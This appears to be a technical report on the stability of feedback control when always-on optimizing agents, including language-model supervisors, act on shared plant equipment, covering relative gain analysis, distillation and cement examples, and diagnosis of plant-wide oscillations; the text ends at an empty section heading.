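# Stability and oversight of always-on optimizing agents in closed-loop operations

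## How feedback loops work, and why several can be unstable together

The closed loop is control engineering's basic method for keeping a machine, process or network at a desired condition while its surroundings change. A controller measures a quantity, acts on it, and measures the result. Closed loops hold refineries at temperature, keep power grids at their frequency, and match the number of running servers in a cloud service to demand. Most run day and night without human intervention. Engineers have long understood single loops, but several loops on shared equipment are harder because each controller reacts partly to what the others have just done. As a result, controllers that work properly alone can together cause swings in the shared system.

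A thermostat in a heated room has all the parts of a feedback loop. The temperature on the dial, say 20°C, is the *setpoint*, the value at which the controller tries to hold the measured quantity. The error is the difference between the setpoint and the reading. A good thermostat opens the radiator valve in proportion to the error, and its *gain* is how far it opens the valve per degree of error. The room also has a gain, which is how many degrees it warms for a given valve opening. Stability depends on the product of the two gains, so a controller that suits a large hall may respond far too strongly in a small bedroom.

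The radiator needs several minutes to heat up, and the sensor on the wall needs a little longer to register the change. The *loop delay* is the time between an action and the moment its effect appears in the data the controller acts on. During this delay the reading stays low, so the valve stays open although enough heat is already on its way, and the room gets too warm. The valve then closes, late again, and the room gets too cold. Whether these swings shrink or grow depends on both gain and delay. The longer the delay, the lower the gain has to be to keep the swings from growing.

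A *limit cycle* is an oscillation that neither dies out nor grows without bound. Every simple on-off thermostat produces one, perhaps a degree wide, and nobody minds. Designers keep it tolerable with a *deadband*, a range within which the controller ignores changes. The heating comes on below 19.5°C, goes off above 20.5°C, and does not switch in between. Designers may also impose a *dwell time*, the minimum time between two changes to the same setting, so that a heat pump does not start and stop every few seconds. The deadband sacrifices a degree of precision, and the dwell time lets the room temperature drift for a while after someone opens a window.

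### The layers of industrial control

A large plant has many control loops, which engineers stack in layers by speed. In the regulatory layer at the bottom, controllers receive measurements from sensors and send commands to valves, breakers and motors. Most of these are PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Supervisory control, the next layer up, provides setpoints for the loops below. It usually uses model predictive control (MPC), software that predicts the plant's behavior a short way ahead with a mathematical model and picks the moves with the best predicted outcome. Above that, real-time optimization works out the most economical operating point for the whole plant. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how decisions travel down this chain, from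 long-period planning at the top to the regulatory layer, which carries them out within seconds.

The stack works because its layers run at different speeds. If a lower loop settles well before the upper layer acts again, the upper layer can assume its commands have been carried out. When the upper layer speeds up or the lower one slows down, that assumption fails and the layers start to interact. Supervisory and lower-level loops have cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 guide from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to securing the computer systems that run physical equipment.

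Real plants are less automated than the textbook stack. The lecture slides *Supervisory control*, by the process-control researcher Sigurd Skogestad, describe real-time optimization as rare in industry and MPC as much less common outside refining and petrochemicals than people expected around 1990. Manual control is still common, so in many plants a human operator serves as the slow upper layer.

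A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. As NIST explains, engineers often keep it independent so that a failure of the ordinary controls cannot disable it, although some newer designs let the two communicate. The safety system limits the damage that an unstable control layer can do, but it does this by stopping production. A plant that relies on it to end oscillations will be safe but will often be shut down.

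### Where AI agents enter

AI agents are mostly being added to the upper layers. In *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that schedule production, tune process parameters, coordinate equipment, diagnose faults and plan repairs. They say that industrial use is at an early stage, that many agents follow predefined workflows, and that existing methods are still limited in process decisions and control.

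An *always-on optimizing agent* is software that runs without a stopping point and keeps changing a live system to improve some objective, such as throughput or energy use. An agent that diagnoses a faulty pump may choose its own steps, but it finishes, and a person can check the diagnosis before anyone touches the pump. An always-on agent has no last step after which someone could check the result. A fixed controller like the thermostat also runs continuously, but it follows the same rule toward a target set from outside, while the always-on agent changes the targets itself. The agent doesn't have to use AI. A conventional optimization program that rewrites setpoints every hour without asking anyone also fits the definition.

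When the agent is a language model, its speed determines where it can be placed in the control system. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys ways of connecting such models to control systems and argues for using the model as a slow supervisor. The model picks setpoints, limits or controller gains every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller with proven stability runs with those values until the model's next answer. Control engineers already know how to analyse the problems this creates. The model's thinking time is a delay, because each answer is based on data from before the thinking began. A failed call is equivalent to a lost message, which leaves the old values in force, and a plausible but wrong answer acts as a disturbance.

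Du and Chan rank the model's possible roles by how tightly it couples to the fast loop. A model that only interprets logs and goals is the easiest to certify, a supervisor or planner comes next, and a model that issues control actions directly offers the weakest guarantees. They sketch a stability argument for the supervisor. If the lower loop withstands any bounded disturbance, and large model errors are rare, with a known limit on their frequency, the whole system should stay within a band around its target. The band widens with the size of the errors and the interval between calls to the model. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

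Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested this arrangement on a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Every five minutes a language model proposed purity setpoints for the two products, and an MPC controller carried them out. The baseline was the same controller without the language model. The model helped when the column had to reach a new target away from its normal operating point. In the conditions that suited it best, the accumulated error was at most about 36% of the baseline's. When the column only had to hold steady through a disturbance, the accumulated error was about ten times larger with the model than without it. Since the controller was the same in both cases, the extra error came from the model changing setpoints when it should have left them alone.

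Rosenthal also placed an *arbiter* between the model and the column. An arbiter accepts or rejects an agent's proposed actions before they reach the system. This one copied the simulated plant, ran the copy 30 minutes forward under the proposed setpoints, and blocked the proposal if the copy broke any of nine limits. At one operating point, the worst accumulated error fell from 11.5 to 0.77. But the purity specification sat exactly on a safety limit, which caused 534 of the arbiter's 590 interventions in a run of 250 tests and made it impossible to run the column at an operating point where the model had behaved well.

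### Two stable agents, one unstable loop

Rosenthal's column had one supervisor. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show what a second one can do. Let x(k) be the error at step k, and let an agent correct it at every step by subtracting a fraction g of the error, using data that are d steps old:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−d)

With fresh data (d = 0), each step multiplies the error by 1 − g. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step, a gain between 1 and 2 overshoots but still converges, and a gain above 2 makes the error grow with each step. With stale data, the loop is stable only for g below 1 when the data are one step old, and below about 0.62 when they are two steps old.

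These limits come from trying solutions of the form x(k) = zᵏ, which turns the rule into the polynomial equation zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + g = 0. The error dies out if every root z has a size below 1. *Increasing delay as a strategy to prove stability* (2025) lists the conditions that any such polynomial must meet, one of which is that its constant term, here g, be smaller than 1 in size. This condition gives the exact limit for d = 1, but for d = 2 it is not sufficient, and the true limit is lower. Setting the size of z to 1 and solving shows that, for any d, the largest stable gain is 2·sin(π/(4d+2)), and that at this gain the error swings with a period of 4d + 2 steps. With ten steps of staleness, the limit is about 0.15.

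Now take two agents, each with g = 0.6 and data one step old. Alone, each is comfortably stable. The roots have size √0.6, or about 0.77, so the swings shrink by roughly 23% a step. If both agents correct the same error, their corrections add up and the total gain is 1.2. The roots then have size √1.2, about 1.095, and the swings grow by about 10% a step. Suppose the error is zero until a disturbance pushes it to 10 at step 0:

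| Step | Error with one agent | Error with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −14.0 |
| 4 | −4.4 | −11.6 |
| 5 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 1.7 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −25.5 |

Nothing changes at step 1 because the agents' reading predates the disturbance. At step 2, the two agents each subtract 6, which takes the error from 10 to −2. At step 3, they still have the old reading of 10, so they subtract another 12 and push the error to −14.

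Both agents follow their rules correctly, and the log of either one would contain reasonable corrections to a real error. Each agent passes any test run on it alone. Each would also pass a check like Rosenthal's if it were simulated without the other. Du and Chan's stability template doesn't cover the first agent on its own, because the template requires a disturbance with a fixed bound, and the second agent's corrections act as a disturbance that grows with the error.

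In theory, the swings in an unstable system grow forever, but in a real plant they stop growing once a valve is fully open. The process then settles into a large, repeating oscillation called a limit cycle, unless the safety system shuts it down first.

Several changes would make the pair stable again. Halving both gains brings the total back to 0.6 and reproduces the one-agent column of the table. An arbiter that lets only one agent act at each step has the same effect. Fresh data would raise the limit to 2, above the pair's total of 1.2. A dwell time of two steps also works, because each correction then shows up in the data before the next one. If both agents act together on every second step, the error goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4. A deadband of plus or minus 1 would not change the two-agent column, because every error in it lies outside the band.

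All the remedies that change the agents' behaviour require someone to know that there are two agents. These remedies can also stop working if the data link slows down. Two agents with a gain of 0.3 each are stable when the data are one step old, barely stable at two steps, and unstable at three, where their combined gain of 0.6 exceeds the limit of about 0.45. Stale data are common. NIST mentions 5 and 60 seconds as typical intervals at which a control centre collects readings from its field devices, and a language model's processing time adds to the delay.

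Two agents correcting exactly the same error is the extreme case. More often, one controller's actions disturb a quantity that another controller is managing. Engineers call this *loop interaction* and measure it with the relative gain. When loops interact, the loops' gains do not simply add up, and whether the loops are stable together depends on the equipment as much as on the controllers.

### Two questions

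Anyone running such a system needs to know when interacting agents will destabilize it, which can't be learned by testing each agent alone, and what people should watch. The *operator*, the person on duty who watches the running system and can intervene, has limited time and attention. Swings that grow by 10% a step double in less than eight steps, which is most of a working day if a step takes an hour and under eight seconds if a step takes one second. A swing in one quantity can also set off alarms on many others, up to an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can respond.

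Researchers on AI risk have raised the same concern. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list destabilising dynamics among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. Their best-known example is the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it, and Hammond and colleagues stress that such speed leaves people little time to react. They also distinguish agents with fixed strategies from agents that keep learning. In the arithmetic above, a learning agent's g would change from week to week, so a pair that was stable at installation might not stay stable. They acknowledge that most research on these dynamics has used small abstract games and simple learning algorithms. Process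 engineers, however, have dealt with the same problem in physical equipment for decades, often with only two loops.

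## Two control loops on one distillation column

Distillation is the standard textbook case of two loops on shared equipment. A column separates the liquid fed to it into a lighter component, which boils more easily, and a heavier one. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as the top product, and the rest, called *reflux*, runs back down the column and washes the heavier component out of the rising vapour. The liquid that doesn't boil at the bottom leaves as the bottom product.

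A typical two-component column has five measured quantities and five flows or heat duties to adjust, according to O'Reilly's *Description of Distillation Control*. Pressure and the two liquid levels usually have their own simple control loops. That leaves reflux and steam to control the compositions of the top and bottom products.

Each handle moves both qualities. Extra reflux makes the top product purer but also sends more of the light component down to the bottom. Extra steam drives the light component out of the bottom but pushes more of the heavy component up to the top. The best-known numbers come from the University of Alberta, where Berry (1973), in *Terminal composition control of a binary distillation column*, studied how to control both ends of a column. The Wood and Berry model gives the change in the share of light component at each end, after the column has settled, for one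 extra unit of reflux or steam:

| | One unit more reflux | One unit more steam |
|---|---|---|
| Light component in top product | +12.8 | −18.9 |
| Light component in bottom product | +6.6 | −19.4 |

*Comparative Studies on Decentralized Multiloop PID Controller Design Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2013) used the full model as a test case. That model also contains delays. Steam starts to act on both ends of the column after three minutes. Reflux starts to act on the top after one minute but on the bottom only after seven, because the extra liquid has to flow down tray by tray.

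### What closing the second loop does to the first

Engineers normally use reflux to control the top and steam to control the bottom. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much each controller's gain changes when the other one is running. In *On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control*, Bristol (1966) proposed measuring this change with the *relative gain*. It is the gain from a handle to a quality with all other loops open (controllers off, handles fixed), divided by the same gain with all other loops closed (controllers on and holding their own quantities exactly at setpoint).

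For two loops the formula takes three lines. Write u₁ and u₂ for the changes in the handles and y₁ and y₂ for the changes in the qualities:

y₁ = g₁₁u₁ + g₁₂u₂

y₂ = g₂₁u₁ + g₂₂u₂

With the second loop open, u₂ is zero and the gain from u₁ to y₁ is simply g₁₁. With the second loop closed, its controller keeps y₂ at zero, which requires u₂ = −(g₂₁/g₂₂)u₁. Putting that into the first equation gives a gain of g₁₁ − g₁₂g₂₁/g₂₂. The ratio of the two gains is

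λ = 1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁/(g₁₁g₂₂))

For the Wood and Berry column, λ is about 2.01. One more unit of reflux raises the light component by 12.8 at the top and by 6.6 at the bottom. The steam controller cancels the change at the bottom by adding 6.6/19.4, or 0.34, units of steam, which also lowers the light component at the top by 6.4. The net gain at the top is then 6.4, half of the original 12.8.

The halving matters most when someone switches the fast steam loop to manual, because the reflux controller's effective gain then doubles. If an engineer tuned the controller with the steam loop running, to an effective gain of 0.6 in the previous section's step-by-step arithmetic, the gain rises to 1.2, above the limit of 1 for data one step old. Tuning each loop with the other one off avoids this, but the loops are then sluggish when both run.

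If the pairing is swapped, steam controls the top and reflux controls the bottom. One more unit of steam lowers the top by 18.9 and the bottom by 19.4. To restore the bottom, the reflux controller adds 19.4/6.6, or 2.94, units of reflux, which raises the top by 37.6. The top ends up 18.7 higher instead of 18.9 lower. The relative gain is about −1.01. It is negative because closing the reflux loop reverses the direction in which steam moves the top.

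Engineers collect the relative gains of all possible pairs in a table called the *relative gain array*. Its rows and columns each add up to 1, so in the two-by-two case one number fixes the other three. Al Yousuf and Uhlmann (2021) point out in *On Use of the Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse for Evaluating the RGA* that the values also don't depend on units. For example, measuring steam in tonnes instead of pounds changes every steam gain but leaves the relative gains the same.

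A value of 1 means the other loops do not affect the steady-state gain. Closing them raises the gain when the value is between 0 and 1 and lowers it when the value is above 1. *Interaction*, a textbook chapter on PID control, gives the rule of thumb that coordination between the controllers can improve control significantly when the value is outside the range from 0.67 to 1.5. The value for the Wood and Berry column is outside that range even with the better pairing.

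### Negative values and switching a controller off

Suppose the engineer keeps the swapped pairing. Cutting steam makes the top purer when reflux is fixed, so the controller cuts steam whenever purity is too low. But when the reflux loop is running, cutting steam eventually makes the top less pure, and the controller responds by cutting steam again. If it has integral action, which keeps adding correction as long as an error remains, it will go on cutting steam until the valve is shut.

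The engineer can reverse the top controller's direction, and the two loops may then be stable together. But if the reflux loop drops out, the top controller will again push the wrong way.

This problem is general. The relative gain had rested on an empirical basis until Grosdidier (1986) derived rigorous links between it and closed-loop stability. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005) state the central result in *Multivariable Feedback Control*. If a stable plant has integral action in every loop and one pairing has a negative steady-state relative gain, then at least one of the following is true regardless of tuning: the whole system is unstable, the loop with that pairing is unstable by itself, or the remaining loops are unstable when that loop is open.

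Loops can also go out of service without anyone switching them off. When a valve is already fully open, its controller can't open it any further, so the rest of the plant behaves as if that loop were off.

The reversal can also develop gradually. *Interaction* gives an example with gains of 1, 2, 1 and 1 and a relative gain of −1. The second controller responds only in proportion to its error, with gain k, and the steady-state gain of the first loop is (1 − k)/(1 + k). This falls from 1 when k is 0 to about 0.11 when k is 0.8 and zero when k is 1, and it is negative beyond that. If someone raises k a little at a time, the first loop will get slower and slower and then become unstable, although nobody has changed its settings.

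*Niederlinski's condition* applies the same idea to a whole set of loops. Its index is the determinant of the gain matrix, arranged so that each controller's own gain lies on the diagonal, divided by the product of the diagonal gains. If the index is negative, controllers with integral action that are each stable alone cannot be stable together. For two loops the index is 1/λ, or about 0.50 for the usual Wood and Berry pairing and −0.99 for the swapped one. Bengtsson, Wik and Svensson (2021), in *Resolving issues of scaling for gramian based input-output pairing methods*, use the index to discard bad pairings. A positive index doesn't guarantee a good pairing, because it is necessary for stability but not sufficient.

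With three or more loops, engineers need to check the index of every subset of loops that might be left running, as well as the full set, because switching off a suspect controller is the natural response to trouble. In a three-loop example from Skogestad and Postlethwaite, the full set passes with an index of +0.48, but the pair that remains after removing the second controller has an index of −1.2. All three controllers may run well together for years, yet the plant becomes unstable when an operator switches the second one off. Three loops have only three pairs to check besides the full set, but ten loops have more than a thousand subsets.

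A fallback that freezes a handle at a known-safe setting also opens the loop. The setting may be safe for that handle but still disrupt the other controllers, which depended on the loop being closed. Falling back to a simpler controller on the same pairing keeps it closed.

Good performance doesn't reveal this kind of dependence. Skogestad and Postlethwaite imagine two offices, one in Britain and one in Norway, where each occupant reads the temperature in the other's room and adjusts the heating in their own. The arrangement works with careful tuning and one controller acting in the reverse direction, but only because a hidden loop runs through both controllers and both rooms. If either person stops adjusting the heating, the other has no influence on the temperature they are supposed to control.

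### Remedies and what they cost

Changing which handle controls which measurement is the easiest fix when a better pairing exists. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the example of mixing sugar and water to make a soft drink that is 20% sugar. If the sugar valve controls the total flow and the water valve controls the sweetness, the relative gain is 0.2. Swapping them raises it to 0.8, which makes sense because water is most of the drink and should control the total flow. But there isn't always a choice. On a catalytic cracking unit with three loops, only one of the six possible pairings avoids negative relative gains, and in another three-loop example all six include at least one. The Wood and Berry column already has its better pairing, so it needs a different fix.

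*Decoupling* puts a calculation between the controllers and the reflux and steam flows, so that each controller's command changes only one composition. Inverting the table of Wood and Berry gains shows that, to raise the top composition by 1 and leave the bottom unchanged, the calculation must add 0.157 units of reflux and 0.053 units of steam.

Decoupling relies on differences between gains, and a small model error can erase a small difference. If a single gain falls below its modelled value by a fraction 1/λ, the two handles affect both qualities in the same proportion, and no controller can set them independently. For Wood and Berry's column, this takes an error of 50%. Skogestad and Postlethwaite also analyse a high-purity column with a relative gain of 35, where an error of 2.8% is enough. They note that the physics of a column may rule out such an error in one gain alone, but valves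 that deliver slightly more or less than commanded cause similar trouble on every plant. They advise against using decouplers where relative gains are large.

Even on the milder Wood and Berry column, decoupling wasn't sufficient. The worked example in *Interaction* uses a decoupler that is exact only in steady state, so the loops still disturb each other until the column settles. The example then slows the tuning by cutting both controllers' integral gains by a factor of four. This reduced the interaction considerably, but it made the accumulated error after a disturbance four times larger than in a loop without interaction. Slower tuning can make interaction arbitrarily small, but the plant then runs off specification for longer.

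Saha and colleagues tried to avoid part of that disadvantage by tuning both loops at once, using an evolutionary search to minimise the combined error and control effort. In simulation, both compositions reached their targets with slight overshoot, although reflux and steam oscillated on the way. Tuning the loops together requires a model of the whole column, and Skogestad and Postlethwaite argue that anyone with such a model might as well use a multivariable controller.

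Slowing down only one loop is often enough. This is *separation of time scales*, the principle behind the layers of industrial control. One loop should respond at least five times faster than the other, so that the slow loop affects the fast one only as a gradual drift.

Five is only a rule of thumb, and strong interaction can require a higher ratio. In one of Skogestad and Postlethwaite's examples, with a relative gain of 0.17, closing the second loop multiplies the first loop's gain by six. With response times in the ratio 5 to 1, the pair was stable but oscillated badly, and the oscillation disappeared only at about 22 to 1. Someone also has to choose which quality to control slowly. If the slow loop is tuned to work with the fast loop running, a failure of the fast loop can make the slow one fail too, so separating the time scales doesn't remove the danger of a negative relative gain.

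The remaining option is to replace the separate controllers with one. Model predictive control (MPC) can do this because its model contains all four responses of the column, including the effect of steam on the top and of reflux on the bottom. At each interval, the program plans a series of reflux and steam moves together, within the valve limits. It makes only the first move, then plans again from new measurements. Because no second controller reacts to these moves, the effective gain of reflux or steam no longer depends on whether another loop is switched on.

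Rosenthal measured the benefit of MPC on a simulated column with a relative gain of about 36. At the normal operating point, MPC beat a pair of separate PID controllers in all five test scenarios, with a total accumulated error of 0.122 against 0.836 for PID. MPC did less well away from that point. Rosenthal varied the penalty on large valve moves over a thousandfold range and found that no single setting was best both near the normal operating point and far from it. The setting that worked best near that point performed very poorly elsewhere.

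Skogestad and Postlethwaite argue that a central controller can always outperform separate ones, but it needs a sufficiently detailed model, which costs money to build and keep up to date. They add that separate controllers are easier to tune and tolerate failures better.

Interaction also persists inside the central controller. When two handles have nearly the same effect on two qualities, the program can control the qualities separately only by making large opposing moves. *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (2022) addresses this problem on a debutanizer, a refinery column that removes butane and lighter components. The method flags every pair of handles and qualities with a relative gain above 12, then rounds the model's gains so that nearly identical effects become identical and the controller no longer acts to separate them. Three problematic pairs remained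 after the rounding, and removing them would have required larger changes to the model.

### What a steady-state number leaves out

Bristol's number applies to a plant in steady state, but controllers do most of their work before the plant settles. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the example of a pressurised vessel that separates oil from gas. In steady state, the relative gain is exactly 1 when the liquid valve controls the liquid level and the vapour valve controls the pressure. For swings lasting about ten minutes, it falls to 0.25, while the reverse pairing, with the vapour valve controlling the liquid level, has a relative gain of 0.75. The reverse pairing works better with a delay of five seconds, but the original pairing works better with a delay of one second.

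The steady-state relative gain can also overstate how hard a column is to control. For the high-purity column, it is 35 at steady state but close to 1 for fast changes, because liquid takes time to flow down the tower and the two ends are nearly independent until it does. In simulation, two ordinary controllers tuned to act quickly handled disturbances to the column's feed.

The relative gain does not detect one-way interaction. If the first handle strongly disturbs the second quality but the second handle doesn't affect the first quality, the product g₁₂g₂₁ is zero and λ is 1. In an example with a cross-gain of 5, a change of one unit in the first setpoint could still throw the second quality off by as much as 2.5 units. The loops are stable because no signal travels back, but the column's product may be unsaleable. A relative gain of 1 also doesn't guarantee that either loop can be switched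 off safely. *Interaction* includes a pair of very fast loops with a relative gain of exactly 1 that becomes unstable when either loop is broken.

The calculation also assumes a linear model and an equal number of handles and qualities. Because the model is linear, the gains hold only near one operating point and have to be recalculated for another. When the numbers of handles and qualities differ, engineers often use an approximate matrix inverse, which makes the result depend on the units. Al Yousuf and Uhlmann showed this for a crude-oil column with five handles and four qualities, where making the unit of temperature ten times smaller changed the recommended pairing.

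Several methods take timing into account. The most direct is to calculate the relative gain at the speed at which the loops will operate. Another weights each gain by how quickly it takes effect. *RNGA for non-square multivariable control systems* (2019) applied this second method to a radiator system, which led to a different pairing from the steady-state array. In simulation, the new pairing gave smaller errors and required less control effort.

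Using more dynamic information doesn't always give a better pairing. Bengtsson and colleagues compared methods on a simulated network of heat exchangers, scoring each by its average squared error at the best tuning. The pairing from the steady-state relative gains scored 1,788. Three methods that use the full dynamics all gave the same alternative pairing, which scored 3,235. A fourth, newer method scored 990, but only with slow tuning. With faster tuning it did far worse than the relative gains. The three dynamic methods did poorly because their results depend on how the engineer scales each variable, and rescaling improved them considerably in a larger set of tests. Bengtsson and colleagues think the relative gain array and its variants are probably still the most widely used pairing methods.

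### A cement plant in 2026

In *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026), Svensen, Hørsholt and colleagues applied the array to the hot section of a cement plant. A tower preheats ground rock, a calciner drives carbon dioxide out of it, a kiln fires it into lumps called clinker at 1,300 to 1,500°C, and a cooler brings the clinker down to about 100°C. Hot air from the cooler flows back into the kiln and the calciner, so nearly every adjustment affects the whole line. Plant owners rarely allow experiments on such equipment, and the gains came from a simulator with 755 differential equations.

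The team first paired handles and quantities by hand, on physical grounds. Then they used the array, repeatedly picking the pair whose gain would change least when the other loops closed. The two approaches agreed on only two pairs out of seven:

| Handle | Controls, by hand | λ | Controls, by the array | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler grate speed | Clinker bed height | 1.01 | Clinker bed height | 1.01 |
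| Raw feed | Clinker flow | 1.04 | Clinker flow | 1.04 |
| Exhaust fan pressure | Calciner oxygen | 5.20 | Burning-zone temperature | 8.54 |
| Calciner fuel | Degree of calcination | 13.4 | Clinker temperature | 0.42 |
| Kiln fuel | Burning-zone temperature | 19.4 | Calciner oxygen | 1.61 |
| Primary air | Kiln oxygen | 7.14 | Degree of calcination | 3.87 |
| Cooling air | Clinker temperature | 3.61 | Kiln oxygen | 1.69 |

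Neither column contains a negative value, but the hand-made pairing has some very large ones. In steady state, the kiln fuel keeps only about a twentieth of its effect on the burning-zone temperature once the other loops are closed. The array's pairing mostly has values closer to 1, but some of its assignments are odd, such as using calciner fuel to control the temperature of clinker leaving the cooler at the far end of the line.

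Svensen and colleagues simulated only the hand-made pairing, so their results don't show whether it is better or worse than the array's. Over 50 simulated hours they compared two ways of tuning it, by trial and error and by formulas based on the model. The formulas gave smoother and faster control, which is good evidence for tuning from a model. The burning-zone temperature and the degree of calcination settled quickly with the formulas but took several hours with the trial-and-error settings, partly because those settings drove the primary air to its limit and upset the other loops when it came off the limit.

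Svensen and colleagues also recalculated the array with the cooling air split into three separately adjustable flows. Six of the seven best pairs then had relative gains between 0.90 and 1.58, and the seventh had a relative gain of 4.91. None of the seven pairs included either of the two fuel flows.

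## Tracing an oscillation through a chemical plant

The cement engineers could use a simulator to calculate how each handle affected each quantity. Engineers at a running plant often have to work backwards from dozens of measurements swinging together to find the loop that started the swing. A swing that appears with the same period in several parts of a plant is called a *plant-wide oscillation*. Most of the loops involved are usually healthy and only react to the swing, so testing them one at a time wastes a lot of work.

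Thornhill, Cox and Paulonis (2003) solved one such case at an Eastman Chemical Company plant, reported in *Diagnosis of plant-wide oscillation through data-driven analysis and process understanding*. Jiang, Choudhury and colleagues (2006) describe the data in *Detection and Diagnosis of Plant-Wide Oscillations Using the Spectral Envelope Method*. The plant had three distillation columns, and its computers recorded 48 signals: 14 controlled quantities, the outputs of their 14 controllers, 15 other measurements and 5 setpoints that controllers passed to other controllers. They recorded each signal every 20 seconds for two days, giving 8,640 values per signal.

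Many of these signals oscillated with a period of just under two hours. The cause was the valve of a level controller, LC2. The valve had a deadband of 4%, meaning it did not move until its command had changed by that much. The oscillation disappeared after the valve was repaired.

### Why a sticking valve keeps a loop swinging

A control valve's stem slides through packing, a tight seal that keeps the fluid from leaking out. If the packing grips too hard, the stem stays still while the controller's command changes. Engineers call this fault *stiction*, short for static friction. *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment (CORAL)* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the stem stays still through small changes in the command (the deadband), then breaks free and jumps to a new position, and then follows the command until the command reverses. Some valves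 have the deadband but not the jump.

Integral action turns the fault into a limit cycle. Suppose a process needs a valve to be exactly 50% open, but the valve jumps between 49% and 51%. At 49% a small error remains, and integral action keeps raising the command until the valve jumps to 51%. The error then changes sign, so the command falls until the valve jumps back. Neither position removes the error, so the cycle repeats. With only proportional action, the valve would stop at one of the two positions and leave a small permanent error.

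Tank levels are more vulnerable because a level keeps rising or falling as long as inflow and outflow differ. Engineers call such a process *integrating*. With integral action in the controller as well, a deadband is enough to sustain the swing without any jump, because at every reversal the level drifts further while the command crosses the deadband. Thornhill and Horch (2006), in *Advances and New Directions in Plant-Wide Controller Performance Assessment*, list the combinations:

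| Process | Controller | Valve with deadband only | Valve that sticks and jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrating | With integral action | Limit cycle | Limit cycle |
| Integrating | Proportional only | None | Limit cycle |
| Not integrating | With integral action | None | Limit cycle |
| Not integrating | Proportional only | None | None |

The Eastman loop belongs in the first row. Switching off integral action would probably have stopped the swing, but it would have left a permanent error in the level. Thornhill and Horch recommend this as a stopgap until someone can repair the valve. Another stopgap is to halve the controller's gain, or to raise it by a similar amount if halving makes the swing worse.

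Stopgaps matter because a plant may have to wait years for a repair. *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, a 2002 paper by Desborough and Miller from the control-systems company Honeywell, describes a refinery in Durban where most valves could be serviced only during shutdowns every two or three years. It also describes a plant where repairs kept undoing each other. A team responsible for emissions tightened the packing on valves to stop leaks. Weeks later, operators complained of sluggish, oscillating loops, and to fix this the control engineer told a technician to loosen the same packing.

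### How the swing spreads

Control loops move variability from important quantities, such as product purity, to places that can absorb it, such as buffer tanks and the steam supply, but they don't remove it from the plant. Thornhill and Horch point out that modern plants have less room to absorb variability because they hold less material between units.

They also connect the units more closely. With *heat integration*, a hot stream from one unit warms a cold stream entering another, which saves fuel but also passes temperature swings between units. A *recycle stream* returns unreacted material to an earlier stage. A swing that travels through the recycle returns to where it started, so each unit in the loop is both upstream and downstream of the others. The swing can set off alarms far from its source.

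An oscillation can also disable the optimizers above the control loops. Desborough and Miller report that in 1998 a temperature oscillation appeared in a reactor at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland and spread through the recycle to other equipment. The reactor's model predictive controller was often stuck at its limits, and an optimizer meant to maximise the feed could not run safely. An expert found four badly tuned PID controllers. Retuning them, updating a few of the models and adjusting the temperature limits allowed the optimizer to run again, and throughput rose.

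### Finding the signals that swing together

The first step is to decide which signals oscillate regularly. Measurement noise makes it hard to see a period in the raw data, so engineers calculate the *autocovariance*, which compares a signal with a delayed copy of itself. For a signal x with its average removed and N readings, the autocovariance at a delay of k readings is

Y(k) = (1/N) · Σ x(n)·x(n+k)

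Random noise doesn't resemble its own past, so it contributes almost nothing to Y(k) except at k = 0. A regular oscillation matches itself after every period, so Y(k) oscillates with the same period as the signal but with much less noise.

The next step is to measure the intervals between the points where Y(k) crosses zero. Each interval is half a period. Bauer (2007), in *Get Valuable Information from the Data Graveyard*, divides each interval by the one before it, then divides the average of these ratios by their standard deviation and scales the result by a constant to get an index. An index well above 1 means the intervals are nearly equal and the oscillation is regular.

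Bauer applied the index to nine measurements from a different Eastman process. Four of them scored between 1.84 and 4.97 and had almost the same period, slightly under three minutes. A fifth measurement clearly contained the same oscillation but scored only 0.64, because a larger, slower swing was superimposed on it. Jiang and colleagues note that the method also needs at least five cycles in the autocovariance. For the two-hour oscillation at the first Eastman plant, five cycles take about nine hours.

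Grouping the signals by their *spectra* works better when there are several oscillations at once. A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. Spectral principal component analysis describes each spectrum as a mixture of a few basic shapes and clusters signals with similar mixtures. Thornhill and Horch describe a refinery unit where ten signals seemed to share one oscillation. The analysis separated them into two groups, with periods of about 6.3 and 6.9 minutes, which needed different explanations.

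Jiang and colleagues reported that the same technique produced no useful clusters on the Eastman data, and they proposed the *spectral envelope* instead. At each frequency, it finds the weighted combination of signals that has the largest possible share of its variance at that frequency. The envelope had a clear peak at a period of 1.78 hours. When they ranked the 48 signals by their power at that frequency, the level measured by LC2 and the output of its controller came first. They already knew that LC2 was the cause, so this was not a blind test.

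### Working back to the source

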